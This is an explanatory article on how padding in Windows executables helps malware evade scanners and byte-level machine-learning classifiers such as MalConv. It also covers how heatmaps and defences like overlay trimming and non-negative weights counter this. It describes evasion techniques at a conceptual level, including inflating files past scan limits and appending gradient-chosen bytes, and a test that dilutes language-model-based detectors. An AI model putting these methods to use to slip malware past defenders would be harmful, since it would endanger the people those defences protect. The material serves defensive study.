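# Padding in executable files: how it misleads malware classifiers, and how heatmaps reveal and help correct the error

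## Executable files, kinds of padding and classifiers that read bytes

Padding is the bytes in an executable file that the program can run without. Most files contain a little, because the tools that build programs leave small gaps. Authors of malware (software written to do harm) also add padding to make a file larger or to change how an automated detector rates it. Many detectors are now classifiers, programs that have learned from large collections of labelled files to tell malicious files from harmless ones. Added padding may cause a classifier to pass a malicious file, while a classifier that has learned to associate padding with malware may flag harmless files that contain a lot of it. A heatmap shows how much each part of a file contributed to the classifier's output. Readers can use it to find either error, but only if they know what kind of bytes the bright patches represent.

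### The layout of a Windows executable

Windows programs and the shared libraries they load use the Portable Executable format, or PE. The first few hundred bytes of a PE file form a tiny MS-DOS program that, as Pietrek explained in *Peering Inside the PE* (1994), does little more than print a message that the file cannot run in MS-DOS. The DOS header at the front still matters because it holds the position of the PE header. The PE header gives basic facts such as the type of processor and the number of sections, and an "optional header", which every program needs despite its name, adds the point where execution begins. Then comes the section table, followed by the sections, which are blocks of code or data, usually with names such as .text for compiled code and .data for global variables.

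The section table determines which parts of the file reach memory. According to Microsoft's documentation, each entry records the section's size in memory, its address there, its size on disk and where its bytes start in the file. When the program starts, the Windows loader reads the table and maps each listed stretch of the file into memory separately. In the 2002 update of his article, published in MSDN Magazine, Pietrek adds that data that isn't mapped into memory, such as some debugging information, goes at the end of the file, after everything that is.

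That end region is called the overlay and consists of everything after the last section declared in the table. No entry in the table points to it, so the loader doesn't load it into memory, and a program that never reads its own file runs the same with a huge overlay as with none. The format also allows extra bytes there, as Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) note in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*. An overlay isn't always padding, though. An installer can keep compressed files it needs in the overlay and read them by opening its own file on disk.

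A second kind of unused space comes from alignment. Each section's starting position and size in the file must be multiples of a fixed number of bytes, typically 512. Compiled code rarely fills an exact multiple, so the linker (the tool that assembles the finished file) rounds the size up, and the leftover bytes are slack. The code section of KERNEL32.DLL, a core library of Windows XP, took up 477,184 bytes on disk and used 476,760 of them, which left 424 bytes of slack. Pietrek judged in 1994 that the waste was almost always very small, which is true of 512-byte alignment. The linker in Microsoft's Visual Studio 6.0 aligned sections to 4,096 bytes by default, which can leave thousands of bytes of slack in a single section. The amount of slack therefore depends on the linker and its settings as well as on the program.

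Slack bytes differ from the overlay in one technical respect. They lie inside the size on disk that the table declares, so the loader may carry them into memory along with the section. They have no effect there, because the program never refers to them. (The reverse also happens: a section can be larger in memory than on disk, and the loader makes up the difference with zeros. Those zeros are not in the file, so a classifier that reads the file never meets them.)

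### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector can run a suspicious program in an isolated environment and watch its behaviour, which is dynamic analysis, or examine the file without running it, which is static analysis. In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) chose static analysis and introduced MalConv, a neural network that later researchers have studied and attacked many times. They argued that dynamic analysis needs a specially equipped virtual machine, and that some malware detects the machine and changes its behaviour. They also avoided the usual static method, in which experts decide what to measure and write software to extract it, because malware often ignores the format's rules and is hard to parse. MalConv is a byte-level classifier, which takes in the file's raw bytes and outputs a score. Because it reads the file from front to back, padding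 can affect the score even in the overlay, which Windows skips.

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs for many files come close to the labels, malicious or harmless, that people have already assigned. The network learns to respond to whatever byte patterns went with each label, even if those patterns have nothing to do with harm. Raff and colleagues trained on 400,000 files, half of each kind, and pointed out that the network gets only one label for as many as two million bytes. The training data doesn't mark which of those bytes cause harm.

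The classifier outputs a malware score between 0 and 1, which developers usually read as the probability that the file is malicious. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, 2018), the score of a file x is f(x), and the classifier labels x as malware if f(x) ≥ 0.5, the decision threshold. A harmless file that reaches the threshold is a false positive. A malicious file below it is a miss, and the miss counts as evasion if the file falls below the threshold only because somebody altered it. Suppose a malicious program scores 0.9, but scores 0.4 after its author appends some useless bytes. The program still behaves the same way, but the classifier no longer labels it as malware.

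Choosing a higher threshold gives fewer false positives but more misses. A classifier can also rank files well and still misclassify many of them. Raff and colleagues found this when they compared MalConv with and without an extra penalty during training. On one test set, the penalty raised accuracy from 83.3 to 88.1 per cent, but the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file outscores a randomly chosen harmless one rose only from 98.4 to 98.5 per cent. The ranking had hardly changed, so the gain came mostly from a shift in the scores relative to the threshold.

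Headline figures can also hide false positives. Kolosnjaji and colleagues trained their own copy of MalConv on half of 9,195 malicious and 4,000 harmless files and tested it on the other half. On average, about 93 per cent of the files it flagged were malicious, and it caught about 85 per cent of the malware. Those averages imply roughly 300 false positives among some 2,000 harmless test files, or 15 per cent. The 93 per cent figure looks respectable because more than two thirds of the test files were malware. On an ordinary office computer, where nearly every file is harmless, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber the real detections.

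### Byte sequences and byte images

A byte-level classifier can receive a file in two forms, the first of which is the plain sequence of its bytes. Each byte has a value from 0 to 255, but the value works more like a letter than a quantity, since the same value can be part of a word in one place and part of an instruction in another. MalConv therefore learns a short list of numbers for each value, instead of treating 200 as twice 100.

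Networks of this sort usually take input of a fixed length. MalConv reads up to 2 MB of a file and cuts off the rest. It extends shorter files by "appending a distinguished padding token", as *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) puts it. Implementations represent this symbol, the fill token, in different ways. Kolosnjaji and colleagues describe filling the remaining positions with zeros, but zero is also a legitimate byte value, so the network can't distinguish fill from a run of real zeros. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) describes a version that adds one to every real byte value, so that zero can mean "no byte here". Perasso and colleagues use a 257th symbol, numbered 256, for the same purpose.

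Truncating long files matters as well as padding short ones. Perasso and colleagues ran MalConv with a limit of 1 MB and a second, deeper network with a limit of 100 KB. The overlay sits at the end of the file, so the network may receive none of the overlay if the file is longer than the limit.

Work on the sequence form continues, and *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces it from convolutional networks such as MalConv to transformers, the type of network used in large language models.

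The other form is older. In *Malware Images*, Nataraj, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2011) treated each byte as the brightness of one pixel and laid the pixels out row by row to make a grey-scale picture of the program. Programs from the same malware family (variants descended from common code) looked alike in layout and texture. Using standard image-processing features, the researchers sorted 9,458 samples into 25 families with 98 per cent accuracy. That figure applies to sorting malware by family, not to telling malware from harmless software.

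Later researchers gave such byte images to networks built for photographs, which take images of only one size. De Jonge (2026) follows a typical procedure in *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications*. The file's size determines the image's width, and the height follows from the width. Software then resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, computing each new pixel as a weighted average of neighbouring pixels in the original.

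Raff and colleagues objected to treating executable files as images in 2017. Someone has to choose the image's width and fill the last row, which is often incomplete. Resizing can average pixels, which makes sense in a photograph, but the average of two byte values is a third value that may mean something unrelated to either. The pixel directly above another represents a byte from a full row earlier in the file, and the two bytes are probably unrelated. Raff and colleagues based these objections on how the format works and did not train an image classifier for comparison, and image classifiers have scored well since. The objection to resizing matters most for interpreting a heatmap, because the resized input no longer contains the file's exact bytes.

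### Four things called padding

Researchers use the word "padding" for several of the things described so far. Kolosnjaji and colleagues, for example, use it both for the zeros that fill up the network's input and for bytes that an attacker appends to the file. An invented program shows how much the four meanings differ. It is 10,000 bytes long, its sections align to 512 bytes, and somebody has appended 2,320 useless bytes to it. One classifier reads it as a sequence with a fixed length of 1,000,000, and another reads it as a byte image 32 pixels wide.

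| Position (counting from 0) | Size | What lies there |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,023 | 1,024 bytes | DOS header, PE header, section table |
| 1,024–6,023 | 5,000 bytes | code |
| 6,024–6,143 | 120 bytes | **slack bytes** after the code |
| 6,144–7,443 | 1,300 bytes | data |
| 7,444–7,679 | 236 bytes | **slack bytes** after the data |
| 7,680–9,999 | 2,320 bytes | **appended bytes** in the overlay |
| 10,000–999,999 | 990,000 symbols | **fill token**, only in the input of the sequence classifier |
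| end of the picture's last row | 16 pixels | **blank area**, only in the byte image |

The appended bytes make up almost a quarter of the file but only a small fraction of one per cent of the sequence classifier's input, because 99 per cent of that input is fill. Slack is the smallest item in the file, but with 4,096-byte alignment the gap after the code would grow from 120 bytes to 3,192.

In the picture, the 10,000 bytes fill 312 rows and half of the next, leaving the other half of that row blank. Resizing blurs the boundaries. The overlay starts at the beginning of the 241st row in the original picture, but in the resized one the 172nd row mixes the last slack bytes with the first appended ones, so a bright streak there could belong to either. The problem is worse for large files. When a 2 MB program is resized to 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel represents about 40 bytes. De Jonge therefore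 traces heatmaps back to the file by whole rows instead of single pixels, and treats the result as a rough estimate.

A heatmap can mark any of the four, and each calls for a different remedy. If it highlights the overlay, a defender can use the section table to find where the overlay begins, check whether the program needs it, and see how the score changes without it. If the score depends on useless appended bytes, the classifier needs training examples in which such bytes appear in both harmless and malicious files. If the heatmap highlights slack bytes, this suggests that the linker is the source of the problem, since the malicious and harmless training files may have come from different build tools. In that case, the classifier needs a training set in which the same tools produced both.

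Changing the files won't fix a model that relies on the fill token, because the files don't contain it. The number of fill tokens is the input length minus the file's length, so a network that gives them weight may in effect be judging files by size, and its developer has to make it disregard those positions. If the fill is zeros, an analyst also has to know the file's true length to tell whether a bright run of zeros in the heatmap belongs to the file or was added as fill. If a network that reads files as pictures gives weight to the blank area or to a band smeared by resizing, the fault is in the conversion from file to picture. The developer has to correct it there by changing the picture's width, completing the last row differently, or using a network that accepts pictures of different heights.

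## Padding that makes malware too large to scan

Malware authors were padding files years before anyone trained a network on raw bytes, because padding also works against simpler defences. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Its entry *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020) covers "binary padding" (technique T1027.001), which adds junk data that changes the file on disk but not what the program does. The oldest report the entry cites dates from 2014, three years before MalConv.

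The entry names 31 groups and malware programs. APT29, a Russian espionage group, used large files to get past security products with fixed size limits. BRONZE BUTLER, a group that attacked Japanese businesses, used a downloader that added characters to the end of files. The developers of Grandoreiro, a banking trojan, filled the program's resource section (the place for icons and pictures) with images until each file reached at least 300 MB. The category is loose, though, because it also includes LightSpy, whose appended data is an encrypted configuration file. A program that reads such a file needs it to work.

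### A different hash

A hash is a short string computed from all the bytes of a file. Security companies share lists of known malware hashes, so a scanner can block an exact copy without analysing it. Robinson (2023), in *How Hackers Use Binary Padding to Outsmart Sandboxes and Infiltrate Your Systems*, explains that any padding defeats these lists because changing even one bit of a file changes much of its hash. The new hash doesn't show that the two files are nearly identical. The Patchwork group apparently added only four random bytes to its samples to get new hashes.

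Changing a file's hash doesn't hide malware from a detector that recognises the malicious code or watches what the program does. Antivirus companies also identify malware by patterns called signatures. MITRE ATT&CK lists static signatures among the defences that padding can avoid, while Robinson says that changing the hash doesn't defeat them. Both can be right, because a signature that depends on the file's size fails when the file grows, but one that matches code inside the file still works if the scanner reads the file.

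### Files over the limit

Scanning takes time and memory, so most scanners have a maximum file size, and the maximum varies a great deal:

- Debian's *clamd.conf*, the manual page for the settings of the free scanner ClamAV, gives a default of 100 MB, and only 5 MB for scans that run when somebody opens a file. ClamAV can't scan anything above 2 GB.
- Palo Alto Networks lists 16 MB as the default for Windows executables that its firewalls forward to WildFire, its analysis service, and 50 MB as the most a customer can choose.
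- VirusTotal's *Get a URL for uploading large files* gives 650 MB as the limit for its service, which runs uploaded files through many antivirus engines. It warns that some engines time out on big files or don't scan them.
- OPSWAT's *Supported File Types* gives 2,000 MB for a sandbox, an isolated environment for analysing suspicious files.

A size limit is dangerous only if larger files get through unscanned, which often happens. ClamAV can flag files that exceed its limits, but this alert is off by default. According to NetApp's *Can the file support bypassing virus scan if the maximum file size is exceeded?*, its storage system lets users access oversized files unscanned, even if the administrator has made scanning mandatory.

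Palo Alto Networks' *Advanced WildFire Best Practices* defends low file-size limits on the grounds that most malware is smaller than the defaults and large files are very unlikely to be malicious. A firewall that forwards too many large files may also run out of capacity and skip other files, some of which could be malicious. Yet Unit 42's *Vidar Stealer Unmasked*, a July 2026 report by the same company's threat researchers, recommends configuring security tools to scan files regardless of size. Low limits make more sense for a firewall, which has to keep up with a whole organisation's traffic, than for a scanner on one computer, which has far fewer files to check.

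Malware padded past the size limit still has to run, so a product that monitors running programs can still catch it. Krejsa reported in *GoFlateLoader* that the security company Gen had protected more than 33,000 users from one family of inflated malware since the beginning of April 2026. Gen's products evidently recognised the files or their behaviour, but Krejsa doesn't say at what stage.

### Extra work for analysts

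Padding also slows down the person who has to examine the file. In *Size Matters for Many Security Controls*, an entry in the SANS Internet Storm Center's diary, where security analysts report their findings, Mertens described a case from October 2023. An email linked to a compressed archive that posed as a purchase order. When Mertens tried to unpack it, the disk filled up because the executable inside was exactly 1,000,000,000 bytes long, including a huge run of one repeated value. Only 3 of 54 engines on VirusTotal had flagged the archive. The others may have skipped the file because of its size, although new malware can get a low count for other reasons. Mertens removed most of the filler and could then analyse the file as usual.

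Junk code takes more effort to deal with. Robinson notes that it buries the relevant instructions and can make the tools that translate machine code into readable form take a very long time to open a file. CostaBricks, another program in MITRE ATT&CK's list, includes the entire code of a legitimate open-source application. Junk code mostly hinders people who read code by hand. Automated tools can process far more code, and a large amount of useless code may itself arouse suspicion.

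### Why a huge file fits into a small archive

Huge files are slow to send, but compression removes most of this difficulty for padded malware. ZIP archives usually use DEFLATE, which replaces repeated sequences with instructions to copy earlier bytes. In a long run of one value, every byte after the first can be copied. One instruction can cover up to 258 bytes, and DEFLATE gives the most frequent instructions the shortest codes, so each can take as little as two bits. A million identical bytes need about 3,900 instructions, which take up roughly 1,000 bytes.

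Robinson compressed 5 KB of a single repeated letter to 22 bytes, whereas a 52-character string that ran through the alphabet shrank only to 45 bytes. Random bytes contain almost no repetition for a compressor to use. In Trellix's *SuperSize Me*, two small test programs each had a section of about 10 MB added, and the one with repeated bytes shrank far more than the one with random bytes.

An attacker can therefore email a tiny archive that expands into a huge file on the victim's computer. One archive that Trellix examined was 77.6 KB and held a 664 MB executable. ClamAV also applies its size limit to files inside archives, so an archive can be small enough to scan while its contents are too large. Instead of relying on compression, BRONZE BUTLER's downloader fetched a small file and enlarged it to between 50 and 100 MB on the victim's machine. Robinson notes a drawback of this method: the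 file crosses the network before it is padded, so a scanner may catch it on the way.

### Documented cases and the missing total

*Definition of 'overkill'* (Kopriva, 2020), another SANS diary entry, describes a 130 MB executable that hid 24 kB of malware. Trend Micro's *Emotet returns now adopts binary padding for evasion* covers the March 2023 return of Emotet, a malware family that spreads by email. In April 2026, Unit 42 found 43 files that installed the password stealer Vidar and a cryptocurrency miner, and 29 of them belonged to groups that used filler after the last section.

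| Case | Source | Malicious content | Whole file | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows program, 2020 | Kopriva | 24 kB | 130 MB | not given |
| Emotet library, 2023 | Trend Micro, Robinson | 616 KB | 548.1 MB | under 1 MB |
| Largest Vidar loader, 2026 | Unit 42 | 2.3 MB | 491 MB | about 2.4 MB |

Unit 42 says that most automated sandboxes have a limit of 50 to 100 MB and silently skip anything larger, so a 491 MB file never runs there. The malware that Krejsa described is bigger, typically 700 to 950 MB. Krejsa infers that its developers were targeting VirusTotal, because the files are consistently just above VirusTotal's 650 MB limit. The range is too wide to settle whether they were, but either way researchers can't upload the files to VirusTotal or obtain them there.

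No published figure appears to exist for the share of all malware that uses this tactic. Trellix reported a rise in emails with inflated files in 2023. Among its own detections, inflated Windows executables appeared every month and inflated documents appeared in March because of Emotet, but it didn't compare these detections with malware as a whole. Krejsa's 33,000 is a count of one company's customers. Palo Alto Networks calls very large malicious files rare, but any such estimate is probably too low if it relies on collections that exclude large files.

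### Trimming and comparing sizes

The simplest way to scan these oversized files is to raise the size limit. AWS's *Malware Protection for S3 Expands File Size and Archive Scanning Limits* (2025) announced an increase from 5 GB to 100 GB for files in its cloud storage, far above the size of any file described here. Most scanners have less computing power, and removing the padding takes them less computation than scanning it. Unit 42 advises defenders to have their tools strip repeated filler before applying a size limit.

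To trim accurately, a tool must find where the declared part of the file ends. For a Windows executable, it can add each section's starting position to its size on disk, both of which are listed in the section table. The largest sum is where the overlay begins. Trellix found that the overlay in one file of more than 1 GB began at byte 114,176, and cutting it off left a program of about 100 KB. The sections in Robinson's Emotet sample ended at byte 631,296, which agrees with Trend Micro's figure of 616 KB.

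The same comparison works for other formats that record how much of the file is in use. Trellix tried it on an old-style Word document of 538,142,720 bytes. The document's internal table had room to list 512 blocks of 512 bytes each, so with one more block for the header, the document could use at most 262,656 bytes. The rest, more than 99.9 per cent of the file, was excess.

Mertens warns against removing every trailing filler byte and advises keeping a safe amount, presumably because real data can end in the same value. Cutting at the boundary the section table gives avoids that mistake and also works on the builds Krejsa found with random padding, which have no repeated value to strip. But the cut can remove useful data, such as an installer's files or the certificates that Trellix lists among the most common contents of an overlay, so an analyst should keep the original file. Trimming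 also changes the file's hash, and the analyst needs the original hash to look the sample up in other people's reports.

Comparing a file's declared size with its actual size won't reveal padding inside a section, as in Grandoreiro, because the sizes in the section table include that padding. Trellix examined a program with a resource section of more than 185 MB and found large bitmaps in it, one of them entirely white. The program still ran after the researchers removed the bitmaps. Mertens similarly cut another sample to 8.4 MB and ran it successfully in a sandbox.

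### Detection by size, and its limits

MITRE ATT&CK says that preventive controls can't easily stop binary padding, because it relies on ordinary system features. Its *Detection Strategy for Obfuscated Files or Information* (DET0553, 2025) instead suggests monitoring large files. Separate rules for Windows, Linux and macOS each combine records of new files with records of programs starting, and raise an alert when somebody creates a suspiciously large executable and it then runs. Administrators choose the size threshold, the time allowed between the two events and the user accounts to watch.

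DET0553 gives no recommended values for its adjustable settings and no false alarm rate. Its Windows rule describes a padded file as one with a "large size but minimal legitimate content", but none of the settings measures content, so opening a big game installer straight after downloading it could trigger the alert. An organisation could reduce such alarms by checking flagged files for an unexplained overlay or extreme compressibility, although the compressibility check would miss files with random padding.

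File size alone has become harder to interpret. Robinson recalls that more than ten years earlier, a file above 5 MB was more likely to be harmless, because malware was small and large programs were mostly games and installers. Newer languages such as Go and Rust copy the libraries a program uses into the finished file by default, so even a Go program that only prints a greeting takes up megabytes. The loaders described by Unit 42 and Krejsa are written in Go, so a few megabytes would be normal for them without any padding. A compiler normally wouldn't produce hundreds of megabytes of one repeated value, but many harmless programs are that large because they contain video, images or other data. A rule that flags every file above a certain size would also flag these harmless programs, and a classifier can learn the same bad rule if most of the large files in its training data are malware.

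## Why appended bytes can lower a malware score

A scanner with a size limit misses padded malware because it never opens the file. A byte-level classifier reads the padding, at least up to its input limit, but a few thousand useless bytes can still lower its score below the threshold without any change to the malicious code. The cause is how the network reduces a million or more bytes to one number. MalConv is the clearest example because Raff and colleagues explained most of its design, and other researchers then attacked that design.

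### MalConv, layer by layer

MalConv reads only the first 2 MB of a file, so malware could grow past that size and keep its harmful part at the end, where MalConv would not read it. Raff and colleagues made the same criticism of an earlier classifier that read only the first 256 KB.

The first layer, the embedding, replaces each byte with a list of eight numbers that the network has learned for that byte's value. Values that play similar roles in programs can end up with similar lists.

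The next layer divides the file into separate windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters to each. At eight numbers per byte, a window holds 4,000 numbers, and a filter is a list of 4,000 weights, one for each number. The layer multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products. The sum is high if the window contains the pattern that the filter came to detect during training. MalConv computes two such sums for each filter, using two lists of weights, then converts one sum to a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the other by it. This value acts as a gate that suppresses the filter's response when it is near 0 and leaves the response almost unchanged when it is near 1. In the version that Kolosnjaji and colleagues describe, the layer also replaces negative sums with zero, so no response is negative.

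Networks for photographs usually stack many layers of narrow, overlapping filters. Raff and colleagues tried up to 13 layers, but accuracy fell, and storing an early layer's responses for two million positions used up the memory of their graphics processors. Wide windows that don't overlap reduce two million positions to 4,195. Even so, one pass through the 400,000 training files kept eight processors busy for almost 17 hours. (The paper gives the network's size as 134,632 trainable numbers, but 128 filters with two lists of 4,000 weights already make 1,024,000. *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory* (2020), which presents MalConv's successor, gives about a million, and that fits the design better.)

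For each filter, MalConv then keeps the highest response from anywhere in the file and discards the other 4,194, a step called global max pooling. The last layers turn the 128 remaining numbers into the malware score.

Taking the maximum response solves two problems. First, the parts of a Windows executable, and the functions inside its code, can come in almost any order, so a detector that expected a pattern at a fixed position would miss it in a rearranged file. Second, a telling pattern may occur only once. Raff and colleagues found that averaging the responses worked less well, which they attributed to thousands of uninformative windows outweighing the one that matters.

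The drawback is that the network uses very little of the file. A window affects the score only if it produces the highest response for at least one filter, so the score depends on at most 128 windows, or 64,000 bytes, which is about 3 per cent of a 2 MB file. The maximum also discards position, and the design does not otherwise distinguish the bytes Windows will load from the rest, so a window from the overlay counts as much as a window of code.

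### A toy case with three windows

Suppose a much smaller network has two filters and reads 1,500 bytes in three windows of 500 bytes each. Filter A responds to a pattern common in malware, and filter B responds to a pattern common in harmless programs. The network multiplies A's highest response by 3, subtracts twice B's highest response to get z, and converts z into a score of 1/(1 + e^−z). A malicious program of 1,000 bytes occupies the first two windows, and the third contains only fill.

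| Window | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1: headers | 0.2 | **0.6** |
| 2: code | **0.9** | 0.1 |
| 3: fill | 0 | 0 |

The highest responses are 0.9 and 0.6, so z = 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = 1.5. The score is 0.82, and the network labels the file as malware.

Now somebody appends 500 useless bytes, which replace the fill in the third window. Filter A outputs 0.3 for these bytes, and filter B outputs 2.0.

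| Window | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1: headers | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2: code | **0.9** | 0.1 |
| 3: appended bytes | 0.3 | **2.0** |

B's maximum now comes from the appended window instead of the headers, and the headers no longer affect the score. The new z is 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 2.0 = −1.3, which gives a score of 0.21. The network labels the file harmless, although the program runs as before.

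The code still contributes 2.7 to z. An appended window can only raise a filter's maximum or leave it unchanged, so it can lower the score only through filters that count towards a benign verdict. Most useless bytes would have no effect. If filter B had responded to the appended window with 0.4, neither maximum would have changed and the score would have stayed at 0.82.

### How often appended bytes succeed

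Raff and colleagues expected MalConv to be considerably harder to evade than detectors that look for exact short byte sequences, which a single changed byte can defeat. Kolosnjaji and colleagues tested this in 2018 by appending up to 10,000 bytes to each of 200 malicious files, using the model's gradients to choose the bytes. A gradient gives the change in the score for a slight change in an input number, and computing it requires the network's internal weights. With 10,000 bytes appended, about 1 per cent of the network's input, MalConv classified 60 per cent of the files as harmless. Random bytes had little effect.

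The researchers said that their small training set and their input limit of one million bytes, instead of two million, may have made evasion easier. They also found that the end of a file is a weak place for an attacker to add bytes, because the gradients were far larger for the first bytes of the input than for later ones. Files differ in length, so fewer of them have real content at later positions for the network to learn from.

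Suciu, Coull and Johns repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*. They compared three copies of MalConv. One was trained on about 8,600 files, to match the earlier study. Another came with EMBER, a public collection of Windows programs. The third was trained on 12.5 million files, 2.2 million of them malicious, partly from the security company FireEye. For each copy, they took 400 malicious files it had correctly detected and appended 10,000 bytes to each file.

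| Training files | Random bytes | Bytes copied from harmless files | Bytes chosen with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 8,600 | 0% evaded | 9% | 1% |
| 900,000 (EMBER) | 0% | 2% | 33% |
| 12.5 million | 0% | 1% | 71% |

The toy case predicts the zeros for random bytes, since a window without any pattern that a filter has learned rarely produces the highest response. The low figures for copied bytes are more surprising, because the researchers copied from the beginnings of harmless files, where the headers strongly influence the score. These figures are probably low because malware has ordinary headers too, so an appended one seldom exceeds the maximum that the file's own header has already set.

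The copy trained on the most data was the easiest to fool with chosen bytes, although it classified unaltered files more accurately than the small one (89 per cent against 73). Suciu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a network with more training data learns longer byte patterns, so a single gradient calculation better guides the choice of bytes. Poor training therefore can't be the only reason for the 60 per cent figure. The 10,000 bytes filled only 20 of the 4,195 windows, and 500 bytes, which fill one window, were enough to fool both larger models on 13 per cent of the files.

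Appending also has limits. In a sample of 200 malicious files, 13 per cent were longer than MalConv's input, so the network would never read anything added at the end. The first 1,000 windows supplied 79 per cent of the maxima, and the appended bytes have to outweigh what the network finds there. The attack tests used only files below 990,000 bytes, so they provide little evidence about large programs.

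#### The attack that didn't reproduce

Suciu and colleagues obtained the figures in the table with their own, simpler method. When they tried to follow the 2018 method, none of the altered files evaded detection. One deliberate difference they name is that their network extended short files with a special fill token, as the original MalConv does, while Kolosnjaji and colleagues used zeros.

The choice of fill can affect training, but fill alone seems unlikely to explain a drop from 60 per cent to zero. Windows that contain only fill are identical and produce identical responses, so overwriting 20 of them doesn't change any maximum as long as at least one remains. Neither group trained two networks that differed only in their fill, which would have settled the question. Suciu and colleagues also found that some of the appended bytes kept cycling through the same values, so the method may be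 sensitive to details of the set-up.

The two groups also disagreed about random bytes. Suciu and colleagues quote success rates of up to 15 per cent from the earlier study, but found zero in their own. Differences in how the groups chose their files may explain much of this. The network of Kolosnjaji and colleagues missed about 15 per cent of malware even without padding. They describe their 200 test files as randomly chosen and don't mention excluding those the network had missed. Suciu, Coull and Johns used only files that the network had detected. If the earlier sample did include missed files, random padding may have had no effect in either study, and the 60 per cent includes some files that would have evaded detection without padding.

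#### Attackers without the model

Suciu and colleagues tested whether files that fooled one of two large models, EMBER's and their own, also fooled the other, and at most 2 of 400 samples did. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives a defender some protection. But the researchers left stronger attacks for later work, and an attacker doesn't always need gradients. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) used a search that needs only the scores a model returns. With 10,000 bytes in the overlay and slack space, the search lowered MalConv's detection rate on 500 malicious files from 94.2 to 85.0 per cent.

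They attacked two other byte-level networks in the same way. MalConvGCT, a newer version of MalConv, dropped from 95.0 to 70.2 per cent. AvastConv, which has four convolutional layers and averages its responses instead of taking the maximum, dropped only from 97.8 to 93.6 per cent. Averaging seems to have helped against this attack, but AvastConv's rate fell to 31.2 per cent when the researchers inserted 4,096 bytes between the headers and the first section.

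Detectors that don't read raw bytes can have a similar weakness. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) describes a model that uses 2,381 measurements designed by experts, including some of how random the bytes look in different parts of the file. Appended bytes change such measurements without changing the program. In 2019 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, published a note on a "concatenation bypass" in Cylance's antivirus products, which relied on machine learning. Adding data to known malicious files could make the products accept them as harmless.

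### Padding a description of the file

Some newer detectors never receive the file's bytes, but padding can still affect them. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) tested decision models, which appeared in September 2026. A decision model takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without generating text.

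To use such models on executables, the researchers first ran analysis tools on each file and turned the results into a plain-text description. The description lists the file's sections, imports (system functions the program calls), capabilities and strings (readable text in the file), followed by up to 16 functions translated back from machine code. One detector, A2, passes the internal numbers that a model called CLM-8B produces for this text to a small trained classifier. Another, A1, combines the model's answers to 32 questions about specific behaviours. The researchers' own system, S1Mal, combines A1 and A2.

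The padding test added harmless import lines and strings to the files' descriptions, not to the executables themselves. The table gives the share of 111 malicious files that each detector caught, with padding as a percentage of the description's length. The threshold allowed at most 1 per cent false positives on a separate set of harmless files.

| Detector | No padding | 5% padding | 25% padding |
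|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 78.38% | 63.06% | 41.44% |
| A2 | 88.29% | 63.96% | 50.45% |
| S1Mal | 90.99% | 85.59% | 63.06% |

Padding cut the number of files A2 detected from 98 to 56, and more than half of that loss came with the first 5 per cent of padding. The mechanism differs from MalConv's. At 25 per cent padding, only about 4 per cent of the model's answers to the behaviour questions changed. But small shifts in many answers add up, and because the threshold is strict, a small drop in the score can leave a file undetected. The model's direct verdict on whether a file was malware didn't change for any file, but a detector based on that verdict caught only 8.82 per cent of malware in the main test.

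The test shows that harmless content can dilute the evidence in a description, but not that an attacker could get the same effect by padding a real program. The researchers' software limits imports to about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) and strings to about 300. In a trial run, the average description of a malicious file was 4,385 tokens long, so a quarter of it is nearly 1,100 tokens, more than both limits combined. The limits would matter less for a file with a short description. The researchers also counted only the 111 files for which they had answers at every level of padding, and the model's limited reading length probably excluded files with long descriptions.

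### Removing the overlay

The obvious remedy for appended bytes is to remove them before the classifier reads the file. Kolosnjaji and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that simple appending can be detected by checking the headers or section table, and the calculation used to trim oversized files shows exactly where to cut. Without the overlay, no appended window can displace anything. The developer has to trim the training files in the same way, or the classifier will process files that differ from those it was trained on.

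Removing overlays makes a classifier less reliable on programs that keep real content there, above all installers. For example, two installers made with the same tool may carry different content in their overlays, one an office program and the other malware. Without the overlays, both files contain only the same small unpacking program. The classifier has to give them almost the same score, so it will either pass the malicious installer or flag the harmless one. A defender can avoid this by unpacking the overlay and scanning its contents separately, but that requires software for every installer format, and Raff and colleagues built MalConv partly to avoid such format-specific work.

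Removing appended bytes leaves any padding inside the declared part of the file. Suciu and colleagues changed only slack bytes, again using the model's gradients, and up to 15 per cent of files evaded the EMBER model and 28 per cent evaded the largest model. They changed an average of only 291 bytes on EMBER and 1,117 on the other. Slack lies next to real content, often within the same 500-byte window, so a small change there can alter a response that already affects the score. Extra sections are a bigger gap in this defence because the section table declares them like any others. When Gibert and colleagues inserted sections taken from harmless programs, MalConv's detection rate fell from 94.2 to 26.2 per cent.

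### Weights that can't be negative

In the toy case, the appended bytes lowered the score because the network subtracted filter B's response. In 2018, Fleshman and colleagues proposed preventing such subtraction by allowing only zero or positive weights in the layers after the maximum, so that each filter's response either raises the malware score or has no effect on it.

A new window can only raise a filter's maximum or leave it unchanged. If every later weight is zero or positive, a higher maximum cannot lower the score, so a file that was above the threshold stays above it however many windows somebody adds. A small exception arises because a file usually ends partway through a window. Appended bytes replace the fill in the rest of that window, which could weaken the filter's response there.

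A non-negative network can't use evidence that a program is harmless. A backup tool, for example, may encrypt files much as ransomware does, and an ordinary classifier can offset this with signs of legitimate software. Gibert and colleagues report that accuracy on unaltered files drops slightly with this rule. It also offers no protection when an attacker changes the malicious content itself, because a weaker match lowers the maximum.

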